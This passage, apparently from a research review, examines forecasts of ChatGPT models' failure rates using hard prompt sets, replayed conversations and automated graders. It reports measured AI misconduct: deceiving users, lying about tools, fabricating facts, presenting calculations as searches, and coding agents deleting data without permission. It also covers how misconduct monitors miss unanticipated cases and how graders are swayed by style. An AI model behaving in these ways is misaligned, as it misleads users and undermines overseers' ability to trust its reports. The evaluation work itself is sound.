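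Neither method was good at predicting the size of a change. Hard-set scores often exaggerated it. GPT-5.2 cut the failure rate on hard prompts about hate almost eightfold, while the rate in real use roughly halved. The random samples underestimated 10 of the 12 large changes whose direction they got right. Part of this underestimation may come from selecting the largest measured changes, since chance is more likely to have inflated those.

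### Turning a hard-set score into a forecast

To forecast a rate from a hard-set score, Williams and colleagues looked at how the two had gone together in earlier models. Let x be a model's failure rate on the hard prompts in a category and q its failure rate in use. For each category they fitted

log q = α log x + β

Doubling the hard-set rate doubles the forecast if α is 1 and leaves it unchanged if α is 0. Zero has no logarithm, so they first applied the Jeffreys smoothing described in the previous section. They then fitted α and β to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and entered GPT-5.4's hard-set rate to get its forecast.

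Fitting two parameters to only three models can give misleading forecasts, as it did for sexual content. Of the three models, GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate on hard prompts (3.9%) but the highest in use (88.7 per 100,000), while GPT-5.1 had the highest on hard prompts (6.6%) but the lowest in use (53.0). The best fit therefore has a negative α, about −0.96, which implies that models that fail more often on hard prompts fail less often in use. For GPT-5.4, which failed on 6.7% of hard prompts, it gives a forecast of 53.9 per 100,000, about half the real rate.

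The fit for non-violent wrongdoing failed for a different reason. The earlier models had failed on 7.7% to 16.3% of the hard prompts. GPT-5.4's failure rate of 0% was far outside that range, and the formula converted it to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The earlier scores were also unstable. Seven weeks later, in the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1's failure rate in this category as 1.0% instead of 16.3%, and GPT-5.2's as 0.7% instead of 7.7%.

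The next table compares the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with its real rates, all per 100,000 replies. The "no change" column forecasts that GPT-5.4 will behave like GPT-5.2, so it shows the rate measured for GPT-5.2.

| Category | From random sample | From hard set | No change | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
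| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

The median multiplicative error was 1.5 for forecasts from the random sample, 1.9 for forecasts from the hard set and 1.4 for the "no change" forecast, which reuses the old rates. A developer would have made better forecasts by reusing the old rates than by using the hard set.

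Another way to predict GPT-5.4's real rates is to multiply GPT-5.2's real rate by the ratio of the two models' hard-set scores. This gives 152 for sexual content, 62 for harassment and 48 for hate, all closer to the real rates than the fitted formula's predictions. But this method does worse than the formula in four other categories, and it breaks down in the two where GPT-5.4 scored zero on the hard set.

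### How the researchers scored the forecasts

Multiplicative error is easy to understand but awkward for statistical tests, so for their formal comparison Williams and colleagues used the binomial negative log-likelihood. If the forecast is p, and K of N real replies fail, the score per reply is

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) ÷ N

The more probability a forecast gave to the observed count, the lower its score. On average, a forecaster gets the lowest score by giving the true rate.

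This rule gives more weight to common failures. The penalty for a given multiplicative error is roughly proportional to the real failure rate, so the penalty for being wrong by a factor of two is about 30 times as large for sexual content as for self-harm.

The researchers then subtracted one method's score from the other's in each category and averaged the differences. They used a sign-flip test to see whether chance could explain the result. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to favour either. With nine categories there are 512 ways to assign the signs, and the p-value is the share of these that give an average at least as favourable to the random sample as the observed average.

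Against the hard set, 24 of the 512 did, so p = 0.047. The random sample scored better in six of the nine categories, but three of them (sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism) account for 97% of its advantage. Leaving out any one of the three raises p to 0.094. In these same categories, the fitted formula sloped the wrong way or was applied to scores of zero. The result therefore partly reflects the conversion, and only partly the hard set.

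### No clear win over assuming no change

Williams and colleagues also compared the random sample with "no change" in all 20 categories, including misconduct such as deceiving the user, which the hard set doesn't cover. The random sample scored better in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The test doesn't support the claim that the simulation forecasts better than the old rates do.

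This result depended on a few categories. The simulation predicted fabricated facts in 127.2 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 322.3. For calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 presented calculations as searches, it predicted 1.7 and the real rate was 35.2. The simulation did best on lying about tools, where it predicted 198.2 for GPT-5.4 and the real rate was 206.8. GPT-5.2's rate had been 65.0, so a forecast that reused it would have missed the tripling.

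The simulation looks more useful in categories whose rate changed more. Its multiplicative error was smaller than that of "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. Sorting the categories this way almost guarantees such a pattern, however, because "no change" is nearly right wherever the rate changed little. A developer also can't know before release which group a category will fall into.

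The paper reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and real rates across the three releases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 when the forecast comes from the simulation and about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast.

Combining the two sources seems to work better than either. If the simulation is consistently too low or too high in a category, the error should largely cancel when one simulated rate is divided by another. The forecast is then

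new rate = old real rate × (simulated rate of new model ÷ simulated rate of old model)

For hate, this gives 17.9 × 25.1 ÷ 14.3, or about 31 per 100,000, which is closer to the real rate of 39.0 than either the simulation or the old rate. Over the nine categories of disallowed content, the median error falls to about 1.2. This calculation covers a single release whose real rates were already known, so it needs testing on other releases.

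### What the researchers registered, and what they corrected

Besides the two rounds of forecasts described in the previous section, Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and scoring rule in advance. After seeing the real rates, they found two errors in their own inputs. One was a programming mistake that had made the hard-set forecasts worse than they should have been. The other was a copying mistake: they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made "no change" look worse. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. The paper gives the p-values at each stage:

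| Version of the analysis | Simulation against "no change" | Simulation against hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, before seeing real rates | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing real rates | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts that OpenAI filed before the release did not significantly beat either alternative. The lowest p-value, 0.006, came from a comparison with miscalculated hard-set forecasts. Correcting them raised it to 0.047, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say that this result should not count as confirmatory because they made the correction after seeing the outcome. They deserve credit for publishing all three versions, since the middle row alone would have given readers much too favourable an impression.

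### Forecasts in the system cards

OpenAI has published forecasts of disallowed content in ChatGPT for three releases, but actual rates have been published for only the first.

In a pilot described in the GPT-5.4 card of March 2026, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.2's conversations using the new model. It estimated, for example, that 99.9534% of the new model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI expected the real violation rates to be lower than its forecasts because ChatGPT has safeguards that the simulation leaves out.

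Williams and colleagues later measured higher rates than forecast in 10 of the 11 categories. The forecasts add up to 181 violations per 100,000 replies and the measured rates to 312. The pilot correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in only four categories. For instance, it forecast a fall in replies that encourage emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but these rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000. OpenAI had concluded that very significant increases were unlikely, but the rate for hate doubled and the rate for extremism rose more than fivefold, both from low levels. Some of the discrepancy may come from measurement, since the card and the paper give different rates even for GPT-5.2. For sexual content, the card gives about 60 per 100,000 and the paper gives 88.7.

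In the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, OpenAI forecast that about 56 in every 100,000 replies would violate the harassment policy. It called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. For example, when it replayed GPT-5.4 on that model's own conversations, it got different rates from the real ones. Nobody has published a check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts. By July, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real rates infeasible, but it said it would prioritize such checks in future cards.

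In the July card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI emphasizes changes more than absolute rates. It simulated both Sol and GPT-5.5 and compared the results, which removes some of the errors the simulations share. It forecast that sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad replies about mental health would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. It found no other significant change in disallowed content. OpenAI accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category and did not correct for testing multiple categories, so one false alarm would be normal across around ten categories.

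The July card's forecast for Sol is 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies, while GPT-5.5's forecast in April was 56. Most of the drop must come from changes in how OpenAI measures the rate, because the July comparison found no significant difference between the two models in this category. Comparing forecasts across cards would therefore suggest a large improvement in safety that probably didn't happen.

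OpenAI checked the new simulation by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misconduct such as deceiving users. This test measures how well the simulation reproduces a known model's known traffic, which is easier than forecasting how a new model will behave with its own users.

OpenAI has roughly checked another forecast against actual use. It simulated Sol's use by replaying its employees' coding tasks, and forecast that serious misconduct, such as deleting data without permission, would be more frequent than with GPT-5.5. When it monitored Sol's use inside the company, it saw increases of similar size. Some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an early version of Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on the older model's traffic.

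OpenAI seems to have put less weight on the ChatGPT forecasts since then. Its September Astra card included hard-set results and a simulation of employees' coding tasks, but no forecast of disallowed content in ChatGPT. The model-safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, also has a hard set but no such forecast.

### The case for hard sets

OpenAI built the hard set to expose weaknesses and show progress on them, and does not present the scores as forecasts. The Astra card says its tests for users under 18 focus on difficult cases and rare risks, so the results should not be read as estimates of how often failures occur in typical use. Williams and colleagues agree that such tests remain crucial for finding out how a model behaves under stress. Hard sets are therefore still worth using even if they predict prevalence badly, but quoting their scores as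 if they described ordinary use would be misleading.

Hard sets have a mixed record of showing progress. Excluding extremism, the hard-set score moved in the same direction as the failure rate in real use in 16 of 24 comparisons, somewhat better than chance. For violent wrongdoing, the two moved in opposite directions at all three releases. With GPT-5.2, for example, the hard-set failure rate halved while the real rate rose by a quarter.

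A defender of hard sets can reply that the failure rate in use doesn't depend only on the model either. It also changes when people start asking for different things, or when OpenAI changes the instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. When two models are compared on a hard set, they get the same prompts, so only the models differ.

The rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2 may be an example. On replayed conversations from GPT-5.1's users, GPT-5.2 produced less disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.1 had (37.8 per 100,000 against 56.2), which agrees with the hard set. At the following release, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 100.3, apparently on conversations from its own users. If the simulation hadn't changed much in between, GPT-5.2 had improved on a given set of prompts, as the hard set indicated, but users received disallowed sexual content more often because they were sending more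 of the prompts on which the model fails.

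## Can automated graders be trusted when failures are rare?

Every rate in the previous sections depends on a grader's verdicts. People can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, so evaluators rely on automated graders, and all graders make mistakes. A few mistakes barely change the result on a hard set, where a model may fail on one prompt in ten, but on a random sample, where it may fail in one reply in 5,000, false alarms can easily outnumber the real failures.

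### How a grader works

The simplest grader is a language model that is given the safety policy, a user's message and the reply, and prompted to judge whether the reply breaks the policy. Some graders give a score instead. In *CAREBench*, a test of child safety, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) had three models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate each reply from 1 to 5, then applied a cut-off to the ratings to classify the reply as acceptable or unacceptable.

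Mu and colleagues found that language models are more accurate when they answer one narrow question than when they apply a long policy all at once. Their grader therefore checks 21 short statements about a reply, one of which is that the reply contains disallowed content. For each statement, the grader's prompt includes part of the policy and some worked examples, and the grader answers yes or no. The probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" become a score, and a score above a threshold counts as a yes.

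To check the grader, the researchers used their 518 hand-labelled replies, which were artificial. They adjusted the prompts and thresholds to fit these labels, and measured accuracy with graders of four sizes:

| Grader | Training compute, relative to the largest | Accuracy, average over all statements | Accuracy, "disallowed content" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 7.4% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 92.5% |
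| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 92.9% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 96.9% |

The last column is less reassuring than it looks. The accuracies of the two smallest graders add up to almost exactly 100%, which is what one would see if the smallest flagged every reply and the next one flagged none. In that case about 7.5% of the replies contained disallowed content, and a grader that never flagged anything would be 92.5% accurate. The large grader's 3.1% of errors could then mean that it missed two in five of the unsafe replies, or that it missed none and wrongly flagged about 3% of the safe ones. These possibilities have very different consequences, so a validation should report both sensitivity (another name for recall, here the share of unsafe replies that the grader flags) and specificity:

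specificity = safe replies passed ÷ all safe replies

The 93.6% is also probably a little flattering, because the researchers had tuned the prompts on the same kind of artificial replies.

### One set of replies, three safety rates

The table shows the not-unsafe rates that all three graders gave in Mu and colleagues' WildChat test.

| Grader | Helpful-only model | Rule-based model | Model with human safety data |
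|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's own grader | 69.3% | 96.0% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI's in-house moderation classifier | 73.7% | 95.9% | 99.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 85.7% | 95.2% | 98.8% |

The helpful-only model's score varies by 16 points, although its replies are the same in every row. The other two models' scores vary by only about a point each. Llama Guard 2 found the fewest unsafe replies from the helpful-only model but the most from the two safety-trained ones, so it isn't simply more lenient than the other graders. It applies Meta's risk categories, so part of the difference may come from Meta's policy rather than grading mistakes.

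All three graders rank the models in the same order, but the size of the gaps depends on the grader. The helpful-only model produced 7.7 times as many unsafe replies as the rule-based model according to the paper's own grader, and 3.0 times as many according to Llama Guard 2. The gap between the two safety-trained models varies even more. The rule-based model produced 22 times as many unsafe replies as the model trained on human safety data according to the paper's own grader, but about four times as many according to either of the other two. When one model has only seven flagged replies out of 3,950, a few more flags can change the ratio substantially.

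### Why most flags can be false

If p is the true share of unsafe replies, the grader will on average report

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the unsafe replies that the grader catches, and the second counts the safe replies that it flags by mistake. Suppose the true rate is 20 per 100,000, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99.9%. The observed rate is then

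0.0002 × 0.9 + 0.9998 × 0.001 = 0.00018 + 0.00100

or about 118 per 100,000, nearly six times the true rate. In a sample of 200,000 replies, the grader would raise 236 flags, of which 36 would be real and 200 false. It would also miss four unsafe replies.

The same grader would do well on a hard set. If a model really failed on 10% of the prompts, the observed rate would be 9.1%, and only about one flag in 100 would be false. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which the two kinds of error cancel out. In terms of unsafe replies, it is

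(1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

which is about 1% for this grader. It overstates any failure rate below 1% and understates any rate above it. A grader that performs well on a hard set can therefore still be unsuitable for measuring prevalence.

OpenAI's graders must have a higher specificity than the grader in this example, in at least some categories. Williams and colleagues reported extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 of GPT-5.4's real replies. Even if all of those flags were false, the grader wrongly flagged fewer than 5 in 100,000 safe replies, a specificity above 99.995%. But that rate doesn't show how many of the flags were correct, which can only be found out by reading the flagged replies.

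### Correcting the rate with human labels

If the evaluator knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the formula can be turned around to recover the true rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model graders, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a sample that people have labelled. Since the labelled sample is itself limited, they include its uncertainty in the error bars. Writing o for the observed rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

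[o(1 − o) ÷ n + (1 − p)² × c(1 − c) ÷ m₀ + p² × s(1 − s) ÷ m₁] ÷ (s + c − 1)²

where n is the number of graded replies, m₀ the number of labelled safe replies and m₁ the number of labelled unsafe ones.

When failures are rare, the middle term dominates. Suppose the evaluator in the example has graded 200,000 replies and has human labels for 10,000 safe replies and 100 unsafe ones. The corrected rate is 20 per 100,000 with a standard error of 36, so the true rate could plausibly be between zero and about 90. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from estimating specificity, because 10,000 safe replies would produce only about ten false flags. Even half a million labelled safe replies would only reduce the standard error to about 10. The grader would then be unnecessary, because the human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.

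A small error in the assumed specificity has the same effect. If the evaluator assumed 99.95% instead of 99.9%, the corrected rate would be 76 per 100,000, and at 99.88% it would be negative. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling more of whichever kind of reply contributes more uncertainty. This helps, but at these rates almost all of the labels already need to go to safe replies. Their method suits ordinary quality scores better. In one of their examples, about 200 labels give an interval less than ten percentage points wide.

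When failures are rare, having people read the flagged replies takes much less work. The example has only 236, and readers would find that 36 are real failures. The rate is then 36 ÷ 200,000 ÷ 0.9, or 20 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 3 if sensitivity is really 90%. This method doesn't require an estimate of specificity.

It still requires an estimate of sensitivity, which is hard to get because the missed failures are scattered among nearly 200,000 unflagged replies. If people read 5,000 of those and found nothing unsafe, the rate of missed failures could still be as high as 60 per 100,000, three times the true rate of all failures. The evaluator is more likely to find missed failures by reading replies that scored just below the threshold. Another option is to test the grader on unsafe replies collected elsewhere, though these may be easier to recognise than the ones the grader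 misses.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card includes a check of this kind for the monitor that looks for misconduct by coding agents. The monitor caught 99–100% of the cases in two test sets. On 21 real transcripts that people had rated as serious, it gave a serious rating in 97.6% of attempts, but on 63 borderline transcripts it did so in only 69%. OpenAI also simulated unanticipated misconduct by removing the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, although it gave 95% of them at least the next rating down. A grader's sensitivity to known failures is therefore a poor guide to how many new ones it will catch.

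### The translation error in GPT-5.5's hate score

A grader can also be wrong about a whole type of reply. In OpenAI's April 2026 results, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hard prompts about hate, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4, so its apparent failure rate was more than double, at 13.2% rather than 5.7%. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations. OpenAI left the score in the table and explained the problem in a note.

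The other models received the same prompts and presumably had the same grader, yet the error seems to have hurt GPT-5.5's results more. This may be because GPT-5.5 translated the texts more often or more faithfully. If so, the grader penalised it for help that the policy permits, and a model that refused to translate would have looked safer.

OpenAI found this error because a score had unexpectedly dropped. A grader that wrongly passed a type of unsafe reply would produce a good score, which gives a developer less reason to investigate. Reading a sample of passed replies as well as flagged ones would help catch both kinds of error.

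### Do graders agree with people, and with each other?

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models built for safety grading on 5,000 replies. The model with the best overall score missed 10.6% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the safe ones, which would be almost 15,000 false alarms in every 100,000 safe replies. It would probably do better on ordinary traffic, because the test includes disguised attacks and replies from models whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The reference labels came mainly from a majority vote of three other language models, so the figures partly measure agreement between models.

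Graders can disagree often, even on replies to blatantly harmful requests. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) had eight graders judge 600 replies to jailbreak attempts, and all eight agreed on only 55.5% of them. One grader, a crude program that looked for refusal phrases, lowered that figure. The best-matched pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, agreed on 94.2%. Each of the four models that wrote the replies ranked safest under at least one grader, though in most cases the scores were too close for the ranking to be reliable.

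Human graders also disagree with each other. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues had a second parent re-label replies to 30 prompts, and the two parents agreed 78% of the time, or 0.525 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhou and colleagues' two annotators reached 0.949 on a similar scale, probably because jailbreak replies are easier to judge than a conversation in which a child becomes attached to a chatbot. Where people disagree as much as the two parents did, a grader can't be right in every case, because some cases have no settled answer.

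### Sensitivity to style

Ideally, a grader's verdict would depend only on a reply's content. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested this by rewriting replies as lists, news reports or stories while keeping the meaning. Human labels barely changed. But on the story versions, the HarmBench grader missed 36% of unsafe replies, up from 12%, and the WildGuard grader missed 12%, up from 2%. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before. The test included only 50 unsafe replies, so these increases amount to 12 replies for HarmBench and five for WildGuard.

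*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 graders on pairs of nearly identical replies, one of which began with an added apology. GPT-4 Turbo almost always judged the apologetic version safer, even though it still contained the unsafe content. When the graders compared replies from two different models, which is closer to normal use, adding apologies to one model's replies moved its win rate by at most 15 points. The graders that agreed best with people were not necessarily the hardest to mislead. In a labelled set where most safe replies contain an apology, a grader can match the human labels just by detecting the apology.

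Both studies used older graders, and some newer ones are much more robust. Zhou and colleagues added text that changed a reply's tone but not its content. This reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b changed its verdicts no more often than when it graded the same reply twice. The grading prompt also matters. The most misleading addition, which also made a new claim, reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts under one prompt and 1.7% under a shorter one with instructions to ignore tone and framing.

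A grader's bias towards certain writing styles matters most for safety rates when the models being compared write differently. A model trained to refuse may apologise often, while one trained to give safe partial answers may rarely apologise. A grader that treats apologies as a sign of safety would favour the first model for reasons unrelated to harm.

### Do graders favour models from their own developer?

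OpenAI uses its own models to grade its models, so a preference for familiar output could raise their scores. The evidence for such a preference comes mostly from tests of general quality. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude graders tended to give higher scores to models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral graders did not. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every grader in a medical test ranked its own answer higher than outside graders did. Hiding which model wrote the answer made little difference, so the graders were probably responding to something in the text.

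*MHSafeEval* (2026) compared verdicts from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on whether chatbots acting as counsellors had said something harmful. The two graders agreed 60% of the time for a GPT counsellor and 62% for a Gemini one. *MHSafeEval* presents these similar rates as evidence against favouritism, but the evidence is weak because agreement rates don't show which grader was more lenient towards which model, and a modest preference would be hard to detect when agreement is this low.

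Favouritism probably matters more in comparisons between companies than when OpenAI compares two of its own models, since both of those should benefit. A panel of graders from rival developers, like the one in *CAREBench*, is a sensible precaution, although it can't remove errors that all the graders share.

### Whose policy defines "unsafe"?

Even a perfect grader only measures compliance with the policy it applies. For the rates in system cards, the developer writes that policy, trains the model to follow it and decides whether the replies comply. Other people may disagree about which replies are failures. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues asked parents to rate replies from a parent's point of view, without showing them any formal policy, and used those ratings to calibrate the graders for most categories. A clinical psychologist did the same for mental health. The resulting test counts a reply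 as a failure if it deepens a child's dependence on a chatbot, which a policy limited to erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm would not cover.

When failures are rare, a small change in policy can greatly change the failure rate. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 replies are unsafe, and the developer then forbids a kind of reply that makes up one in 1,000. The rate rises to 120 per 100,000 even though the model hasn't changed. Relaxing a rule can lower the rate by just as much. GPT-5.5's hate score on a hard set is an example of this effect, because the grader in practice enforced a stricter policy on translations than the one OpenAI had written. Developers could separate the effects of policy changes from those of model changes by keeping old replies and grading them again under the new policy.

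### Does a steady bias cancel out?

A defender of automated graders can accept all of this and reply that developers mostly want to know whether a new model is safer than the old one. If the grader makes the same mistakes on both, the mistakes should cancel out. The algebra partly supports this. With the same sensitivity and specificity for models A and B,

observed difference = (p_A − p_B) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

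If a grader has the same error rates on two models, its false alarms cancel out on average when their failure rates are compared, so any grader that does better than chance will, on average, show which one fails more often. False alarms can still distort an estimate of how often a single model fails.

False alarms still hide changes in rare failures. If the true rate doubles from 20 to 40 per 100,000, the grader in the earlier example would flag 136 replies per 100,000 instead of 118, a rise of only 15%. With 200,000 replies from each model, it would flag 236 for one and 272 for the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. A perfect grader would flag 40 and 80, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

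The argument also depends on the grader's error rates being the same for both models. If specificity were 99.9% on the old model's replies and 99.88% on the new one's, the observed rate would rise from 118 to 138 per 100,000 even if both models were equally safe. That increase would look like a doubling of the true rate.

The three graders in Mu and colleagues' experiment allow a rough test of whether graders' error rates stay the same across models. If two graders each have fixed error rates, their unsafe rates for different models should lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. The paper's own grader and the moderation classifier fit this pattern. The classifier's unsafe rate rises by 0.82 points for each point on the paper's grader between the model with human safety data and the rule-based model, and by 0.83 between the rule-based model and the helpful-only model. For Llama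 Guard 2, the figures are 0.94 and 0.36. At least one grader must therefore have made errors at different rates on different models. It is most likely Llama Guard 2, though OpenAI built the other two graders and they may share some errors.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that an automated grader can reverse the ranking of two models. The models answered biology exam questions, and graders decided whether the answers were correct. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader put it 12.7 points behind because it was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Correcting both scores with a single set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. Lee and colleagues' correction assumes that the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, but here they also depended on which model wrote it. A different correction method, using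 separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

This evidence comes from exam answers rather than safety verdicts, and these graders were unusually poor at the task. But OpenAI has encountered the same problem in its own work. It forecast that GPT-5.5 would fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but warned that removing personal details from conversations might be causing false alarms, possibly at different rates for the two models.

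The steady-bias argument is therefore reasonable for large differences, such as the gap between the helpful-only model and the safety-trained ones, which every grader detected. Evaluators need to check it when differences are small or failures are rare. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with error bars, and making weaker claims when these differ between models. At low prevalence, an affordable first step is to have people read the flagged replies from both models without knowing which model wrote them. If 15% of the old model's flags are real and 30% of the new one's are, the raw comparison has hidden a decline in safety.

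## Can old or public conversations stand in for live use?

Every replay uses a conversation held with a different model, at an earlier date, and often with tools that would now respond differently. OpenAI's forecasts rely on traffic that is weeks or months old, while outside researchers have to use public logs that are often older. Failure rates estimated from replays are close to the real rates for some kinds of failure, but have been off by a factor of 20 for others.

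### Outdated conversations or an unrealistic product?

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can go wrong because GPT-5.2's users sent different messages, or because the simulated product behaved differently from ChatGPT. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations after the release. In the notation used earlier, r(X → Y) is the failure rate when model X answers prefixes from model Y's conversations, and r(X) is X's real rate. Then

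forecast ÷ real rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) ÷ r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) ÷ r(5.4)]

The first bracket measures the error from outdated prefixes, because only the source of the conversations changes. The second measures how far the replay environment differs from the real product, because the model and its users stay the same. The two errors multiply, so they can cancel out. If outdated prefixes double the estimate and an unrealistic environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

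For GPT-5.4, the largest forecasting errors came mostly from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The worst actual error was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted that its rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. If outdated prefixes explain at most a factor of 2.5, the environment must account for a factor of at least eight.

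Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error arose because they did not generate the replies with the software that serves ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. The July check of the new simulation partly supports this. OpenAI found that for disallowed content, the remaining differences between replayed and real GPT-5.5 traffic were mostly small enough to be chance, but for misconduct such as deceiving users, several were too large. The same simulation showed no calculator hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol, but the old environment had missed about 95% of this behaviour, so the result is reassuring only if the new one can reproduce it.

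The limit of 2.5-fold applies only to GPT-5.4. The paper's figures for the previous release allow a similar calculation, and there the outdated prefixes seem to have done more damage. All rates are for GPT-5.2, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Replayed on GPT-5.1's conversations | Replayed on its own conversations | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 37.8 | 100.3 | 88.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.9 |
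| Self-harm | 1.3 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Hate | 27.6 | 14.3 | 17.8 |
| Harassment | 29.2 | 37.6 | 56.0 |

For violent wrongdoing, switching to GPT-5.2's own conversations raised the simulated rate more than fourfold and brought it close to the real one. The prefixes had a larger effect than the environment in seven of the nine categories of disallowed content, including four of the five shown here. The self-harm figure of 1.3 is based on only about two flagged replies, but chance can't explain the gap for violent wrongdoing, roughly 12 flagged replies against 52. The calculation assumes that the middle column comes from GPT-5.2's own conversations, as the paper's layout suggests, and that the simulation software was the same for both columns. If OpenAI changed the software in between, some of the difference attributed to the prefixes came from the environment.

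### How quickly conversations go out of date

The prefixes for the GPT-5.4 forecast were about six to fifteen weeks older than the real conversations they were meant to predict. Even in that time, what people ask can change with the school year, the news or a new feature in the product.

Williams and colleagues compared weekly failure rates for the earlier models and found that, in a typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. The largest changes, though, coincided with new models. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's instructions while each model was in use, so some of the weekly variation probably came from changes to the product rather than from its users.

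They tentatively conclude that a forecast should use only the most recent traffic. They had instead sampled from a long period, hoping to average out seasonal effects. OpenAI has enough users to collect a full sample from a single week. A smaller developer might have to choose between a large old sample and a small recent one, and for rare failures the small sample could easily be worse.

Even recent traffic comes from users of the old model. The GPT-5 models in the study were closely related and had similar features, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work as well when a new model is much more capable than the old one.

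### What one reply leaves out

A replay ends after the new model's first reply, so nobody sees how the user would have responded. The next message in the log doesn't help, because the user wrote it in answer to the old model.

Replaying old conversations can hide failures when the new model refuses more often. Suppose users ask for something the policy forbids in 400 of every 100,000 messages. The old model usually gave a safe partial answer, and most users didn't ask again. The new model refuses, half of the users rephrase the request, and the model gives an unsafe reply to one in ten of the rephrased versions. That makes 20 unsafe replies per 100,000 messages, about as many as in several of the categories in the table above. Replaying the original 400 messages would find none of them, and the old log would contain few rephrased requests to replay.

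Rephrasing does seem to be common. *RAW* (2026), a study of how refusals affect people's behaviour in WildChat, matched prompts that a model had refused with very similar prompts that it had answered. In the three largest groups of risky conversations, both prompts came from the same internet address in 77% to 84% of the matched pairs. This is what one would expect if people often try again after a refusal, although some of the addresses may belong to shared networks or to software that sends the same template repeatedly.

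A new model may also look worse than it is if it has to continue from the old model's mistakes.

Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns barely helped. This is some reassurance when comparing similar models, because users probably react to them similarly, but the finding may not hold when a developer changes how a model refuses. OpenAI's tests with simulated users cover this gap for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but they are deliberately difficult and don't give a rate for ordinary use.

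### Can a model tell that a conversation is a replay?

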